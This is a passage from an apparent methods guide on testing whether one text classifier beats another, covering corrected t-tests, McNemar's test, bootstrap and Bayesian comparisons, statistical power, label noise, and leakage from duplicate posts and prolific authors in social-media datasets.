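Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, demonstrated the problem by simulation. He gave two algorithms the same overall error rate, but one made fewer mistakes on the first half of the population and the other on the second half. A dataset with too many examples from one half therefore favored one algorithm, and the same bias recurred in every split of that dataset. The simulation randomly chose which examples each algorithm misclassified anew for each split, so rho was very low, roughly as in the first column of the table. The false-positive rate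 was still well above 5%, and it rose as he added splits. He concluded that researchers should never use the ordinary t-test on repeated random splits, which he described as the most popular test in machine learning at the time.

### How much the answer depends on rho

The corrected test assumes that rho equals the share of the data held out for testing, which is 0.3 for the team. Other values of rho would give these results for the same twenty differences.

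| Assumed rho | Standard error | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 | 2.98 | 0.008 |
| 0.05 | 0.48 | 2.08 | 0.051 |
| 0.15 | 0.71 | 1.40 | 0.18 |
| 0.30 | 1.04 | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| 0.50 | 1.54 | 0.65 | 0.52 |

A's lead is significant only if rho is below about 0.05, so the team can reject the claim of a clear win without assuming that rho is exactly 0.3.

Besides the letter-recognition examples, Nadeau and Bengio checked their corrected test on a regression problem with normally distributed values and a classification problem with two normally distributed classes. They drew many separate datasets from each, ran the corrected test and several older ones on every dataset, and counted how often each test rejected a true hypothesis and how often it rejected a false one. The corrected test kept its false-positive rate near or below the intended level on these problems too, and still detected real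 differences well.

In many of these simulations, the correlation between differences was lower than the test share, which makes the corrected test conservative. It misses some real differences but seldom produces false positives. The correlation is probably lower because only posts on which A and B disagree affect the difference, and many of these are borderline. A different training set can easily change which classifier gets a borderline post right, so sharing test posts raises the correlation between two differences less than it raises the correlation between two scores.

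Training can have the opposite effect. If the 1,000 posts happen to suit A's way of learning better than B's, A gains on all twenty splits. Suppose this alone made A's lead vary between sets of 1,000 posts with a standard deviation of 2 points. The corrected standard error of 1.04 points would then be about half as large as it should be, and the interval would be much too narrow.

### Why near-ties are difficult

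Recent work on cross-validation has mostly found that confidence intervals are too narrow, and the problem is worst when two methods are almost equally good. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured how often 95% intervals built from the ordinary standard error of k-fold cross-validation contain the true score. The average was about 55% over 1,833 datasets and three kinds of classifier. One of six alternative methods reached about 87% for both logistic regression and decision trees.

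Those intervals are for the score of a single method. In *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2025) prove that comparisons between methods can fail even when the intervals for single methods are accurate. They study a modern interval for k-fold cross-validation that treats the results on individual test examples as nearly independent. The interval is for the average true performance of the classifiers trained in that run.

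The proof that this interval works in large samples needs a condition on two quantities. The first, γ, measures how much the result on a test example changes when someone replaces one training example, leaving aside any change that affects all test examples equally. The second, σ², measures how much the expected result varies from one test example to another. For a training set of n examples, the ratio

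n × γ / σ²

must shrink towards zero as n grows. For a single method it usually does. In the cases that Bayle and colleagues analyse, σ² settles at a constant and γ shrinks fast enough for the ratio to vanish.

They then compare two versions of one method with slightly different values for one setting. As n grows, the versions make nearly the same predictions, so the differences between their results become tiny and σ² shrinks like 1/n². But γ shrinks no faster than 1/n^2.5, so the ratio grows at least as fast as √n, and the condition fails by a wider margin with more data. In their simulations, the intervals for single methods were accurate, but those for the comparison contained the true difference far less often than they should have.

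The proofs cover the Lasso and soft-thresholding, two linear regression methods that set weak coefficients to zero, not text classifiers. But many papers make the same kind of comparison when they test a classifier against a slightly modified version of itself. Showing that each version is stable on its own isn't enough.

*Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (2025) offers a new confidence interval for the difference in average performance between a flexible model and a simpler one, with special treatment for true differences near zero. One version extends the usual interval to include zero. The guarantees hold for large samples and need extra assumptions to cover every kind of near-tie, so they are of limited help to a team with 1,000 posts.

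### The 5×2 test and repeated k-fold cross-validation

Dietterich proposed his own replacement for the ordinary test, the *5×2 test*. The team would do the following:

1. Cut the 1,000 posts at random into two halves.
2. Train A and B on the first half and test them on the second, then swap the halves. This gives two differences between A and B.
3. Add up the squared distances of these two differences from their mean, which gives one estimate of the variance.
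4. Repeat with four more random cuts, and average the five variance estimates.
5. Divide the very first difference by the square root of that average. The result is significant at the 5% level if it is above 2.57 or below −2.57.

The last step uses a single difference because Dietterich found that the mean over overlapping training sets was sometimes badly off, and that this error caused the false positives. Training on separate halves also means that the two classifiers in each pair share no training posts.

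The result of the 5×2 cross-validation t-test depends on the arbitrary order of the splits, because the numerator of t is the first difference measured. Suppose the five pairs of differences, in percentage points, are (4, 2), (2, 1), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, −2). Their mean is 1.0 and the average variance estimate is 1.6, whatever the order. With the 4 first, t is 4/√1.6 = 3.16, which is significant. If the third split had been made first, t would be zero.

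Alpaydin (1999) noticed this in *Combined 5 X 2 Cv F Test* and proposed using all ten differences. His statistic is the sum of their squares divided by twice the sum of the five variance estimates. In the example it is 32/(2 × 8) = 2.0 whichever cut comes first, well below the 4.74 needed for significance. In his simulations, the combined test had fewer false positives than the original and detected more real differences.

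Bouckaert and Frank (2004), in *Evaluating the replicability of significance tests for comparing learning algorithms*, turned this concern into a general criterion, replicability. A test has low replicability if its outcome depends strongly on how the researcher happened to divide the data. According to Demšar's *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (2006), Bouckaert and Frank found the 5×2 test unsatisfactory and chose the corrected resampled t-test.

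The running example shows why averaging helps. If a second team drew twenty new splits of the same 1,000 posts, its mean lead would typically differ from the first team's by about half a point or less, and its t value by about half a unit or less, so a t of 0.96 would be very unlikely to become significant. With five splits, the mean would vary twice as much.

The corrected test also works with repeated k-fold cross-validation. Corani and Benavoli (2015), in *A Bayesian approach for comparing cross-validated algorithms on multiple data sets*, repeat earlier advice to run ten-fold cross-validation ten times. This gives J = 100 differences and a test-to-training size ratio of 1/9, so the standard error is √(0.01 + 0.111) ≈ 0.35 times the standard deviation of the differences.

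All these tests compare learning procedures, but at different training sizes: 900 posts for ten-fold cross-validation, 700 for a 70/30 split and 500 for the 5×2 test. A complex model may do worse than a simple one when trained on 500 posts and better when trained on 900. Dietterich points out that none of his tests can determine which procedure would do better after training on the whole dataset. They also can't show which will do better on next year's posts.

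### Comparing two classifiers on one test set

A team choosing between two trained classifiers for a forum has a simpler problem. It needs to know which of the two is better, and one test set is enough for that. The usual choice is *McNemar's test*, which uses only the posts that exactly one of the classifiers gets right.

Suppose A and B differ on 29 of 300 test posts, with A right on 16 and B on 13. The test statistic is

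(|16 − 13| − 1)² / (16 + 13) = 4/29 = 0.14

The statistic must exceed 3.84 to be significant at the 5% level. Subtracting 1 adjusts for counts being whole numbers. Stata's *Approximate statistical tests for comparing binary classifier error rates using h2oml* (2025) gives a version without the subtraction, which makes the result 0.31.

When two classifiers disagree on only a few posts, the exact coin-toss calculation used above for C and D is better than either formula. It also shows that a three-post lead on a single test set can never be significant. Even if B were never right where A was wrong, the score would be 3 to 0, which has a p-value of 0.25.

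McNemar's test doesn't account for how the classifiers would change with other training posts, so in principle it doesn't compare learning procedures. But its false-positive rate never exceeded 5% in Dietterich's experiments, even when he used it to compare real learning algorithms. He recommends it for algorithms that take too much computation to train more than once, and the 5×2 test for those that researchers can train ten times. His experiments used only two algorithms and three datasets, and he calls his conclusions tentative.

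The test also suits language models that classify posts from written instructions alone. These models need no labelled posts for training, so the team could compare two of them on all 1,000 posts at once.

Adding up McNemar counts over repeated splits is invalid because it counts the same posts more than once, about six times each over twenty splits like the one above. Those twenty splits would give 320 disagreements in A's favour and 260 in B's, with a test statistic of 6.0 and a misleadingly low p-value of 0.014.

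McNemar's test doesn't work for macro-F1, which isn't an average over posts. The *paired bootstrap* does:

1. Draw 300 posts at random from the 300 test posts, putting each one back after drawing it. Some posts will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep A's and B's labels for each post together, calculate both macro-F1 scores on the drawn posts, and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times without retraining anything.
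4. Sort the 10,000 differences and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%. The remaining range is an approximate 95% interval.

If the interval excludes zero, the difference is significant at about the 5% level. Rare classes make the method less reliable. If 15 of the 300 test posts are misinformation, most draws will contain between 8 and 23 misinformation posts, all drawn from the same 15. The method also treats posts as independent, so if posts cluster by author or event, a team should draw whole authors or events instead of individual posts.

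Like McNemar's test, the paired bootstrap compares two trained classifiers. Applying it to the twenty differences from repeated splits would repeat the ordinary t-test's error of treating those differences as independent. To compare macro-F1 over repeated splits, the team can apply the corrected t-test to the differences. The approximation for rho is rougher in this case, because the argument for it concerns averages over posts, and macro-F1 is not such an average.

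### The probability that A is better

Corani and Benavoli's *Bayesian correlated t-test* gives the probability that A is better than B. It starts from a *prior*, which describes how plausible each possible difference was before the experiment, and updates it with the twenty observed differences. A p-value of 0.35 doesn't give this probability, or the probability that A and B are equally good.

The test still needs a value for rho. Corani and Benavoli show that maximum likelihood, the standard method of fitting rho to the data, always gives zero, so they use Nadeau and Bengio's approximation. With a prior that treats differences of every size as equally plausible, the Bayesian result matches the corrected t-test exactly, so the probability that the leading procedure is better is 1 minus half the two-sided p-value. For A, that probability is 83%.

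Under that prior, a 30-point gap between A and B is no less plausible than a half-point gap. A team that expects two similar classifiers to perform about equally well should therefore be less than 83% confident.

The Bayesian test can also give the probability that the difference is too small to matter. The researcher chooses a *range of practical equivalence*, such as one point either way, and the test gives the probabilities that the difference lies below, within or above that range. The results for the running example depend heavily on the chosen range.

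| Range of practical equivalence | A better by more than this | Practically equivalent | B better by more than this |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.5 points | 68% | 24% | 8% |
| ±1 point | 50% | 47% | 3% |
| ±2 points | 17% | 82% | under 1% |

The team should therefore fix the range before seeing the scores. Szymański and Gorman (2020), in *Is the Best Better?*, recommend basing it on how much human annotators differ, or on how much error is acceptable when the labels are used later. If the forum's moderators wouldn't notice one more mistake per hundred posts, one point is a sensible choice.

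Szymański and Gorman compared six part-of-speech taggers, programs that label each word as a noun, a verb and so on. They ran ten-fold cross-validation twenty times on each of two collections of news text. An earlier study had used McNemar's test on a single standard split and found the Stanford tagger significantly more accurate than LAPOS. Szymański and Gorman estimated an 82% probability that the two are practically equivalent, meaning that their accuracies differ by no more than about 0.2 percentage points.

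Their figure is broader in scope than the table above because it comes from a model that combines the two collections and predicts the result on a new one. They say such predictions hold only if the collections are representative of a coherent population. Two collections of American financial news are weak evidence about other kinds of text, especially tweets.

### Several classifiers

Papers often compare more than two classifiers. Six classifiers make fifteen pairs. If all six were equally good and the fifteen tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 54%. The tests aren't independent, because each classifier appears in five pairs, but the chance is still far above 5%.

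The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With fifteen pairs and a threshold of 0.05, a difference counts as significant only if p is below 0.0033. *Holm's method* gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/15, the next smallest with 0.05/14 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is not significant. A team that only wants to compare five new classifiers with one baseline needs only five tests, but should choose them in advance. Both methods work with p-values from the corrected t-test, but they can't fix the errors in p-values from the ordinary t-test.

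A table of averages with the best score in bold has the same problem, even though it includes no formal test. Suppose the team evaluated six equally good classifiers, and the difference between any two had a standard error of 1.04 points. On average, the top scorer would be about 1.9 points above the lowest and about 0.9 points above the mean of all six. A one-point lead is even weaker evidence if A was the best of several classifiers that the team tried.

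Another option is to calculate confidence intervals that are all valid at the same time. *Confidence Intervals for Evaluation of Data Mining* (2025) does this for the accuracy and F-measure of several classifiers on one test set. In an example with 10,000 test cases, logistic regression had the worst F-measure and a nearest-neighbour rule the worst accuracy. Both conclusions hold jointly with about 95% confidence, because each classifier's interval on that measure lay entirely below the others. Classifiers whose intervals overlap may still differ.

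### Several datasets

Showing that one procedure is generally better requires several datasets, because more splits of a single dataset can't support a general claim. An average of raw scores across datasets is hard to interpret, since a two-point gain may be large on one task and trivial on another.

The usual recommendation for comparing two procedures, following Demšar, is to take the mean difference on each dataset and apply the signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and compares the ranks of the wins with those of the losses. Separately collected datasets can reasonably be treated as independent, unlike the splits of one dataset. The test needs at least six datasets to reach significance at the 5% level, because with five, p is 0.06 even if one procedure wins on all of them.

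For three or more procedures, Demšar favours the Friedman test. The researcher ranks the procedures within each dataset, averages each procedure's ranks and tests whether the averages differ by more than chance would explain. The Nemenyi test then shows which pairs differ. With six procedures and twenty datasets, two average ranks must be at least 1.7 apart for the difference to be significant.

The signed-rank test treats a noisy result from 200 tweets the same as a precise one from 20,000. Corani and Benavoli's alternative, the Poisson test, uses the Bayesian probability that one classifier is better on each dataset. If classifier A is better with probabilities of 83%, 90% and 60% on three datasets, the probability that it is better on at least two of them is 89%. The test declares A the winner only if the probability that it is better on more than half the datasets exceeds 95%.

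Corani and Benavoli tried the Poisson test and the signed-rank test on ten pairs of classifiers, formed from five classifiers, using 54 public datasets. The Poisson test found the same seven differences in the first 27 datasets, in the other 27 and in all 54. The signed-rank test found three in each half and six in the full set. In their simulations, the Poisson test was more powerful than the signed-rank test with ten runs of cross-validation per dataset, but usually less powerful with one. The Poisson test's conclusions apply only to the datasets tested, and Corani and Benavoli suggest a hierarchical model for generalising to new ones.

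## How many labelled posts a small difference needs

The corrected t-test showed no significant difference between A and B. The two procedures may be equally good, or 1,000 labelled posts may be too few to detect a real one-point lead. *Statistical power* is the probability that a test gives a significant result when a difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. A team can estimate the power of a comparison before labelling any posts.

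### The standard error of a lead

Take two trained classifiers and one test set of n posts. Give each post a score of +1 if only A gets it right, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. The average score is A's lead in accuracy. The squared score is 1 on posts that exactly one classifier gets right and 0 on the rest, so its average is the *disagreement rate*, d. The variance of the scores is therefore d minus the square of the lead. For a one-point lead that square is only 0.0001, which leaves

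Standard error of the lead ≈ √(d/n)

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the general form of this calculation for comparing language models on the same questions.

A measured lead is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the true lead must be 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.80 in total. The table shows the smallest true lead, in percentage points, that a test detects with 80% power.

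| Test posts | d = 0.05 | d = 0.10 | d = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 7.2 |
| 500 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 3,000 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Posts needed to find one point | 3,900 | 7,850 | 15,700 |

Halving the lead quadruples the number of labelled posts needed to detect it. In the running example, A and B disagreed on 29 of 300 test posts, so the disagreement rate d is about 0.10. If A's true lead is one percentage point, a single test on 300 posts has only an 8% chance of detecting it.

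Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, reached similar figures by simulation. They assumed a two-point lead and a disagreement rate of 10%, drew many artificial test sets and ran McNemar's test on each. The power was about 25% with 500 test items and nearly 80% with 2,000.

### Choosing a disagreement rate

Two classifiers that are each 80% accurate and make unrelated mistakes would disagree, in this sense, on 32% of posts. Real classifiers tend to misclassify the same posts, so d is usually much lower. Card and colleagues fitted a formula for d to results from ten strong language models on a set of English benchmarks. For two models one point apart in accuracy, it predicts a d of about 0.125 when the weaker one is 80% accurate, and about 0.07 when it is 90% accurate. A word-count model and a fine-tuned language model would probably disagree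 more often than those ten did.

A small pilot is a better guide. The 29 disagreements in 300 posts give a 95% interval for d of about 6.8% to 13.5%, so a test for a one-point lead needs between 5,300 and 10,600 posts. The range is wide, but it shows that 1,000 posts are too few.

The team should decide what size of lead would matter to the forum and use that in the power calculation, rather than the lead observed in the pilot. Card and colleagues warn that calculating power from the lead an experiment has just observed only restates that experiment's p-value.

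Posts that come in groups also provide less information than independent ones. If each author contributes m test posts and the scores of two posts by one author have correlation c, n posts are equivalent to about n / (1 + (m − 1) × c) independent ones. With five posts per author and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 posts are equivalent to about 710. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) reports a correlation of about 0.74 among maths problems generated from templates, but only about 0.04 among programming tasks from the same code repository. For the maths problems, the standard deviation of a 100-problem score rose from 2.7 points with 100 templates to 9.2 with ten. The correlation for tweets could fall anywhere between these two values, so a team has to measure it on its own data.

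### Why more splits cannot replace more posts

Miller divides the uncertainty in a language model's score into a part that comes from the choice of test questions and a part that comes from randomness in the model's answers. Asking each question more than once reduces only the second part. In an example where question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, two answers per question cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

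Repeated random splits work much the same way, because they add no new posts. Under the usual approximation for the correlation between splits, twenty 70/30 splits reduce the smallest lead the team can detect from 5.1 points to about 3, and even infinitely many would only reduce it to 2.8.

Repeated splitting still saves a lot of labelling. To detect a one-point lead with a single 70/30 split, the team would need about 26,000 labelled posts, so that the test part contains 7,850. With twenty splits, it would need about 8,800 labelled posts in total.

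In practice the corrected t-test can be weaker still. Eve and colleagues applied it to three image classifiers on small sets of 30 to 800 tissue scans. They had used a large extra test set to establish a real difference in fourteen comparisons. They repeated each comparison on 50 small datasets, with twenty splits of each. The test never detected the difference in nine of the fourteen. Its highest detection rate was 32%, for a difference of about four points with 800 scans, and that rate had levelled off after five to ten splits.

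But in that same comparison, the better classifier had the higher mean over twenty splits in all 50 datasets. The means must have been less uncertain than the test assumed, so part of the lost power comes from not knowing the true correlation. A team with a non-significant result can still reasonably pick the classifier with the higher mean, but it can't claim to have established a difference.

### Variation from the training set

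The formula √(d/n) treats both classifiers as fixed, so it leaves out how much A's lead would change with a different training set. This makes the table too optimistic for a claim about learning procedures.

The Yelp experiment by Eve and colleagues shows how large this omission can be. With 3,000 training reviews, BERT was on average 0.6 points more accurate than XLM-RoBERTa. But the lead had a standard deviation of 1.85 points between small datasets, even though they averaged it over twenty splits and measured accuracy on 600,000 reviews. A researcher with one such dataset could therefore reliably detect only a lead of about five points or more, even with unlimited test reviews. Several separately collected datasets would help, and larger training sets might too.

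Single splits would have been misleading here. XLM-RoBERTa won most of them, but it sometimes failed to learn at all, and those failures pulled its mean below BERT's. BERT ranked first in only 24% of datasets on a single split, but in 56% on the mean over twenty splits. With 1,000 training reviews and a gap of 2.9 points, BERT ranked first on the twenty-split mean 78% of the time.

### What underpowered studies report

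Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. Suppose again that A's true lead is one point and the team tests once on 300 posts. An observed lead must be at least about 3.6 points to count as significant, so any significant lead for A is at least about 3.6 times the true lead. About one significant result in fourteen would favour B.

In 2020, Card and colleagues compared the gains that papers claimed on GLUE, then a standard collection of language tasks, with the smallest gains its test sets could reliably detect. On SST-2, which asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive, the average claimed gain was 0.57 points, but the smallest gain that the 1,821 test sentences could reliably detect was about 1.02 points. On MRPC, a paraphrase task with 1,725 test pairs, the figures were 0.63 and 1.62. Most of the papers reported no significance test, and Card and colleagues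 estimated that only 46% of the comparisons had adequate power.

Researchers were slow to adopt significance tests. In *Are All the Datasets in Benchmark Necessary?*, Xiao, Fu and colleagues (2022) randomly picked ten recent papers that used datasets on which the top systems score almost the same, and found that only two had run a significance test. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a Python library for comparing language models, re-analyses a public ranking and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

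### Two hundred tweets about federal agencies

The study that de Vos and Verberne replicated has all of these problems. Anastasopoulos and Whitford reported it in *Machine Learning for Public Administration Research, with Application to Organizational Reputation* (2018), the preprint of their 2019 guide. They trained an ensemble of decision trees on word counts. Of their 200 labelled tweets, 82 were about moral reputation. They then used the classifier to label 26,402 more tweets and compared 13 agencies.

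Only six of the 1,000 random splits that de Vos and Verberne tried matched the published precision. They report a mean precision of 0.67 and a median of 0.69 in the text, but a mean of 0.69 in the table. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty of roughly 0.18 in either direction from having only 200 tweets.

F1 for moral reputation averaged 0.40. A rule that flagged every tweet would have had a precision of 0.41 and an F1 of 0.58.

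The way the text was prepared explains much of this. Anastasopoulos and Whitford removed common words such as "they" and "is", and words that appeared in fewer than 2% of the tweets. These steps are ordinary, but almost every word in 200 short tweets is either common or rare, so the vocabulary shrank from 1,473 words to 70. One Treasury tweet about a virtual tour was reduced to "new" and "provides". Of the labelled tweets, 25 had no words left and 47 had only one.

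A quarter of the 26,402 unlabelled tweets came out empty, and the classifier had by chance learned to label empty tweets as being about moral reputation. It also gave that label to any tweet containing "learn" or "veteran". The original study concluded that the Departments of Education and Veterans Affairs posted the highest shares of moral-reputation tweets. One would expect these agencies to use those two words most, so the finding may reflect little more than their vocabulary.

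Other ways of preparing the text didn't help. De Vos and Verberne tried six variants, such as keeping rare words or capital letters, with 1,000 splits each. Median precision stayed between 0.59 and 0.71, and the spread remained large. They recommend at least a few thousand labelled tweets for a task like this.

### Rare classes and very small test sets

The chance variation in recall depends on how many test posts belong to the class. Each 60-tweet test part held about 25 tweets on moral reputation. If a classifier finds 30% of such tweets, its recall on 25 of them has a standard deviation of 0.09 by chance alone. The observed standard deviation was 0.10.

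To measure a recall near 80% on misinformation to within five points either way, a team needs about 250 misinformation posts in the test set. If 5% of posts are misinformation, the test set needs about 5,000 labelled posts. The team can also use the table of smallest leads to compare two classifiers' recall by counting only the misinformation posts and measuring the disagreement rate on them.

With so few posts, the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors either way is also unreliable. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small test sets with known true accuracies. Nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time with 100 items, and less often with fewer. If a classifier gets 20 out of 20 right, the interval has zero width, as if its accuracy were certainly 100%.

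For accuracy, they recommend the *Wilson interval*, which common statistics libraries provide. For 20 correct out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. For 240 out of 300, it runs from 75.1% to 84.1%, compared with 75.5% to 84.5% for the usual formula, so the choice of formula makes little difference at that size. It matters more for a rare class. For example, a recall of 7 out of 25 has a Wilson interval from 14% to 48%.

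F1 needs another method. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals for F1 are too narrow on small test sets, and suggest the following instead:

1. Count the correct flags, false alarms, misses and correct rejections, and add 1 to each count.
2. Use the four numbers as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of four shares that add up to 1.
3. Draw a few thousand sets, calculate F1 for each, and keep the middle 95%.

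A fairly typical split of the agency tweets might give 7 correct flags, 4 false alarms, 18 misses and 31 correct rejections. F1 is then 0.39, with an interval from 0.21 to 0.58. Like the Wilson interval, this interval applies to one trained classifier on one test set and assumes that the posts are independent.

Averaging helps only slightly with the smallest datasets. In simulations by Eve and colleagues with 5 to 10 training examples, each test part held one to three examples. Averaging over twenty splits was equivalent to using a single test part 2.2 to 4 times as large, or about ten examples at best.

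### When annotators disagree more than the classifiers differ

All these calculations treat the human labels as correct. Suppose two annotators label the team's 1,000 posts and disagree on 100 of them. A one-point lead is a difference of ten posts, a tenth of the number the annotators disagree on.

If the mistakes are random, they favour neither classifier but make a difference between them harder to detect. With two classes and equally careful annotators, disagreement on 10% of posts means that each annotator mislabels about 5%. Measured against one annotator's labels, a true one-point lead then shrinks to about 0.9 points. The classifiers still disagree equally often, and when they do, exactly one of them matches the label, whether or not the label is correct. The number of test posts needed to detect the lead therefore rises by a quarter, from 7,850 to about 9,800.

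Labelling mistakes are often systematic, though. Annotators may regularly take sarcastic posts at face value, and a classifier that learns to do the same scores higher for repeating their mistakes. Eve and colleagues note that when labels are systematically wrong, a score measures agreement with whoever or whatever produced them. A one-point gain may then mean only that A has learned the annotators' habits better than B has. More splits can't reveal this, since every split uses the same labels.

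Some posts have no right label. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) identifies test items with no stable best answer as one of three recurring sources of label noise. Such items may still be useful for training, where the noise averages out over many examples, but they make poor test items.

The evidence on whether label errors change rankings is mixed. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) tested 16 systems that turn questions into database queries. Correcting the test set changed their scores by −7% to +31% in relative terms and changed the ranking substantially. However, *BigO(Bench)* (2025) cites a 2021 estimate that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average across ten popular test sets, and correcting them left the rankings on two well-known image datasets unchanged. *BigO(Bench)* also describes a programming benchmark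 on which stricter checking cut scores by up to 29%, but only systems with nearly tied scores changed places.

These results are compatible if label errors easily reverse a small lead but seldom reverse a large one. On the 300 test posts, A was right on 16 of the 29 disagreements and B on 13, which gave A a lead of only one point. Changing the labels of two posts could put B ahead.

Only those 29 posts affect the comparison, so checking their labels takes little work. New annotators can relabel them without seeing either classifier's output. Anastasopoulos and Whitford saw signs of unreliable labels before they trained a classifier. According to de Vos and Verberne, they first paid for crowd-sourced labels, found that the annotators agreed too little for the labels to be usable, and labelled the 200 tweets themselves.

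## Splitting social-media posts for a realistic test

A random split of social-media posts can put very similar posts in the training and test sets, so the score measures how well a classifier labels posts much like those it was trained on. Karimi, Yin and Baum (2015), in *Evaluation Methods for Statistically Dependent Text*, give three reasons why tweets are not statistically independent. People discuss an event such as an earthquake for a few weeks and then stop. Hashtags and catchphrases come into use, change meaning and disappear. Users also repost each other's messages, often with small changes. In addition, some users, such as emergency services, write every post in the same form, so posts by one author tend to be alike.

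### Near-copies on both sides of a split

Suppose the team's 1,000 posts include 100 pairs of near-copies, such as a rumour and the same rumour with one word changed. A random 70/30 split puts about 60 of these 200 posts in the test set, and about 42 of the 60 have their near-copy in the training set. If the classifier gets 99% of those 42 posts right and 75% of the other 258, its test accuracy is 78.4%, but it would be 75% on new posts with no near-copy in the training set.

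Each new shuffle separates a different set of pairs of copies, but the number separated is nearly always between 32 and 52, so the score is 2.5 to 4 points too high on almost every split. The mean of twenty splits is about 78.4%. Averaging narrows the interval around that mean but doesn't move the mean towards 75%. A paired comparison doesn't remove the error either, because a classifier that memorises more gains more from the copies.

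Mu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Data Quality through Simple De-duplication*, found exact duplicates in 18 of 20 published social-media datasets. Removing these and near-duplicates shrank the datasets by between less than 1% and 29%. To measure the effect on scores, they deleted every training post that matched a test post and left the test set unchanged. On Twitter 16, a set of 818 tweets about rumours, F1 fell from 62.6 to 51.9, and to 43.0 when they also deleted near-duplicates.

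That was the extreme case. On sixteen of the nineteen datasets they could test, deleting exact copies changed F1 by two points or less. But two points can still be most of one model's lead over another. On the vaccination tweets from *The Longest Month*, the deletion cut the lead of the fine-tuned model BERTweet over GPT-4o, which had seen no training posts, from 3.1 points to 1.6. Mu and colleagues also report that model rankings changed on 17 datasets. This is weaker evidence, because they ranked five snapshots of one model from successive stages of training. The snapshots were often less than two points apart, so chance alone would reorder many of them.

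Researchers sometimes create the copies themselves, either through *augmentation*, which adds altered versions of existing posts, or through *oversampling*, which repeats posts from a rare class. Both are safe only after the split, and only in the training part. In *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019) re-examined a published classifier whose developers had tripled the hateful tweets before splitting. When Arango and colleagues split first, macro-F1 fell from 94.5 to 79.6.

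Text matching can miss altered copies. In *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026) checked a random split of 262,276 Reddit records, including 113,081 altered copies produced by augmentation. Matching by wording flagged 29.1% of the test records as near-copies of training records. Tracing altered records to their sources showed that 50.2% of the test records shared an original with a training record, as did 30% of the test records that text matching had not flagged.

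### Prolific authors

Arango and colleagues also looked at who had written the tweets in Waseem and Hovy's popular hate-speech dataset. Of the 14,949 tweets they could still download, 4,839 were hateful, and two users had written 65% of those. A rule that only recognised these two users would have a macro-F1 of 87%.

Arango and colleagues then split the data so that no user appeared in both the training and test sets. Two published neural networks averaged macro-F1 scores of 43.9 and 34.9 over three such splits. The same networks had scored 73.1 and 79.6 with ordinary cross-validation, after Arango and colleagues corrected the errors in the networks' original evaluation. The comparison is not exact, because the cross-validation scores are for three classes and the user-split scores are for two.

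Some of the drop may also come from a lack of usable data. One user wrote more than 90% of the racist tweets, so putting all of that user's tweets in one part leaves hardly any racist tweets in the other. No split of this dataset can show how well a classifier recognises racist tweets by new authors.

Fixing this requires changing the data. Arango and colleagues limited each user to 250 tweets per class and added hateful tweets from another collection. On the new dataset, the two networks reached macro-F1 scores of 78.4 and 75.8 with no users shared between the training and test sets. They also did better on a third collection, even though the new training set was half the size of the original. On that collection, their F1 on hateful tweets rose from about 21 to 53 and 62, but macro-F1 rose by only four and seven points.

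### Five ways to test a disaster classifier

Karimi and colleagues compared several ways of splitting on one dataset. They sampled 7,500 English tweets from December 2010 to December 2012, leaving out explicit retweets, and paid three annotators to label each one. At least two annotators agreed on 6,580 tweets, of which 2,897 were about a specific disaster, such as Hurricane Sandy. The classifier was a support vector machine, a standard method that separates classes by the widest possible margin. They gave it seven different sets of features and tested each in five ways:

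- *10-fold cross-validation* used random folds.
- The *border split* cut the tweets into ten folds by date. For each test fold, it dropped all training tweets posted within 20 days of a test tweet.
- The *time split* trained on the earliest 90% of tweets and tested on the last 658.
- The *time split with a gap* used the same 658 test tweets but dropped training tweets from the 20 days before the cut-off.
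- The *similarity split* tested on the tweets that had the fewest similar tweets in the dataset.

The table gives the accuracy, in percent, for telling disaster tweets from others.

| Features | 10-fold | Border | Similarity | Time | Time with gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 86.2 | 76.3 | 89.8 | 78.5 | 78.9 |
| Words, hashtags | 92.8 | 81.8 | 89.7 | 80.1 | 77.5 |
| Words, number of hashtags | 87.9 | 79.3 | 85.1 | 82.0 | 81.6 |
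| Words, mentions of users | 86.6 | 74.8 | 89.7 | 78.8 | 79.0 |
| Words, numbers of hashtags and mentions, links | 88.0 | 78.9 | 85.2 | 82.0 | 81.4 |
| Words, word pairs | 86.5 | 74.4 | 89.8 | 78.5 | 78.6 |
| Words, word pairs, hashtags | 92.3 | 79.5 | 90.0 | 77.3 | 73.7 |

A researcher relying on cross-validation would choose the set of words plus hashtags, which scores 92.8%. Under the time split with a gap, it scores 77.5%, the second worst of the seven sets. Random splitting spreads the tweets with a given hashtag over all ten folds, so a test tweet's hashtag nearly always appears in the training data too, whereas a later disaster has new hashtags.

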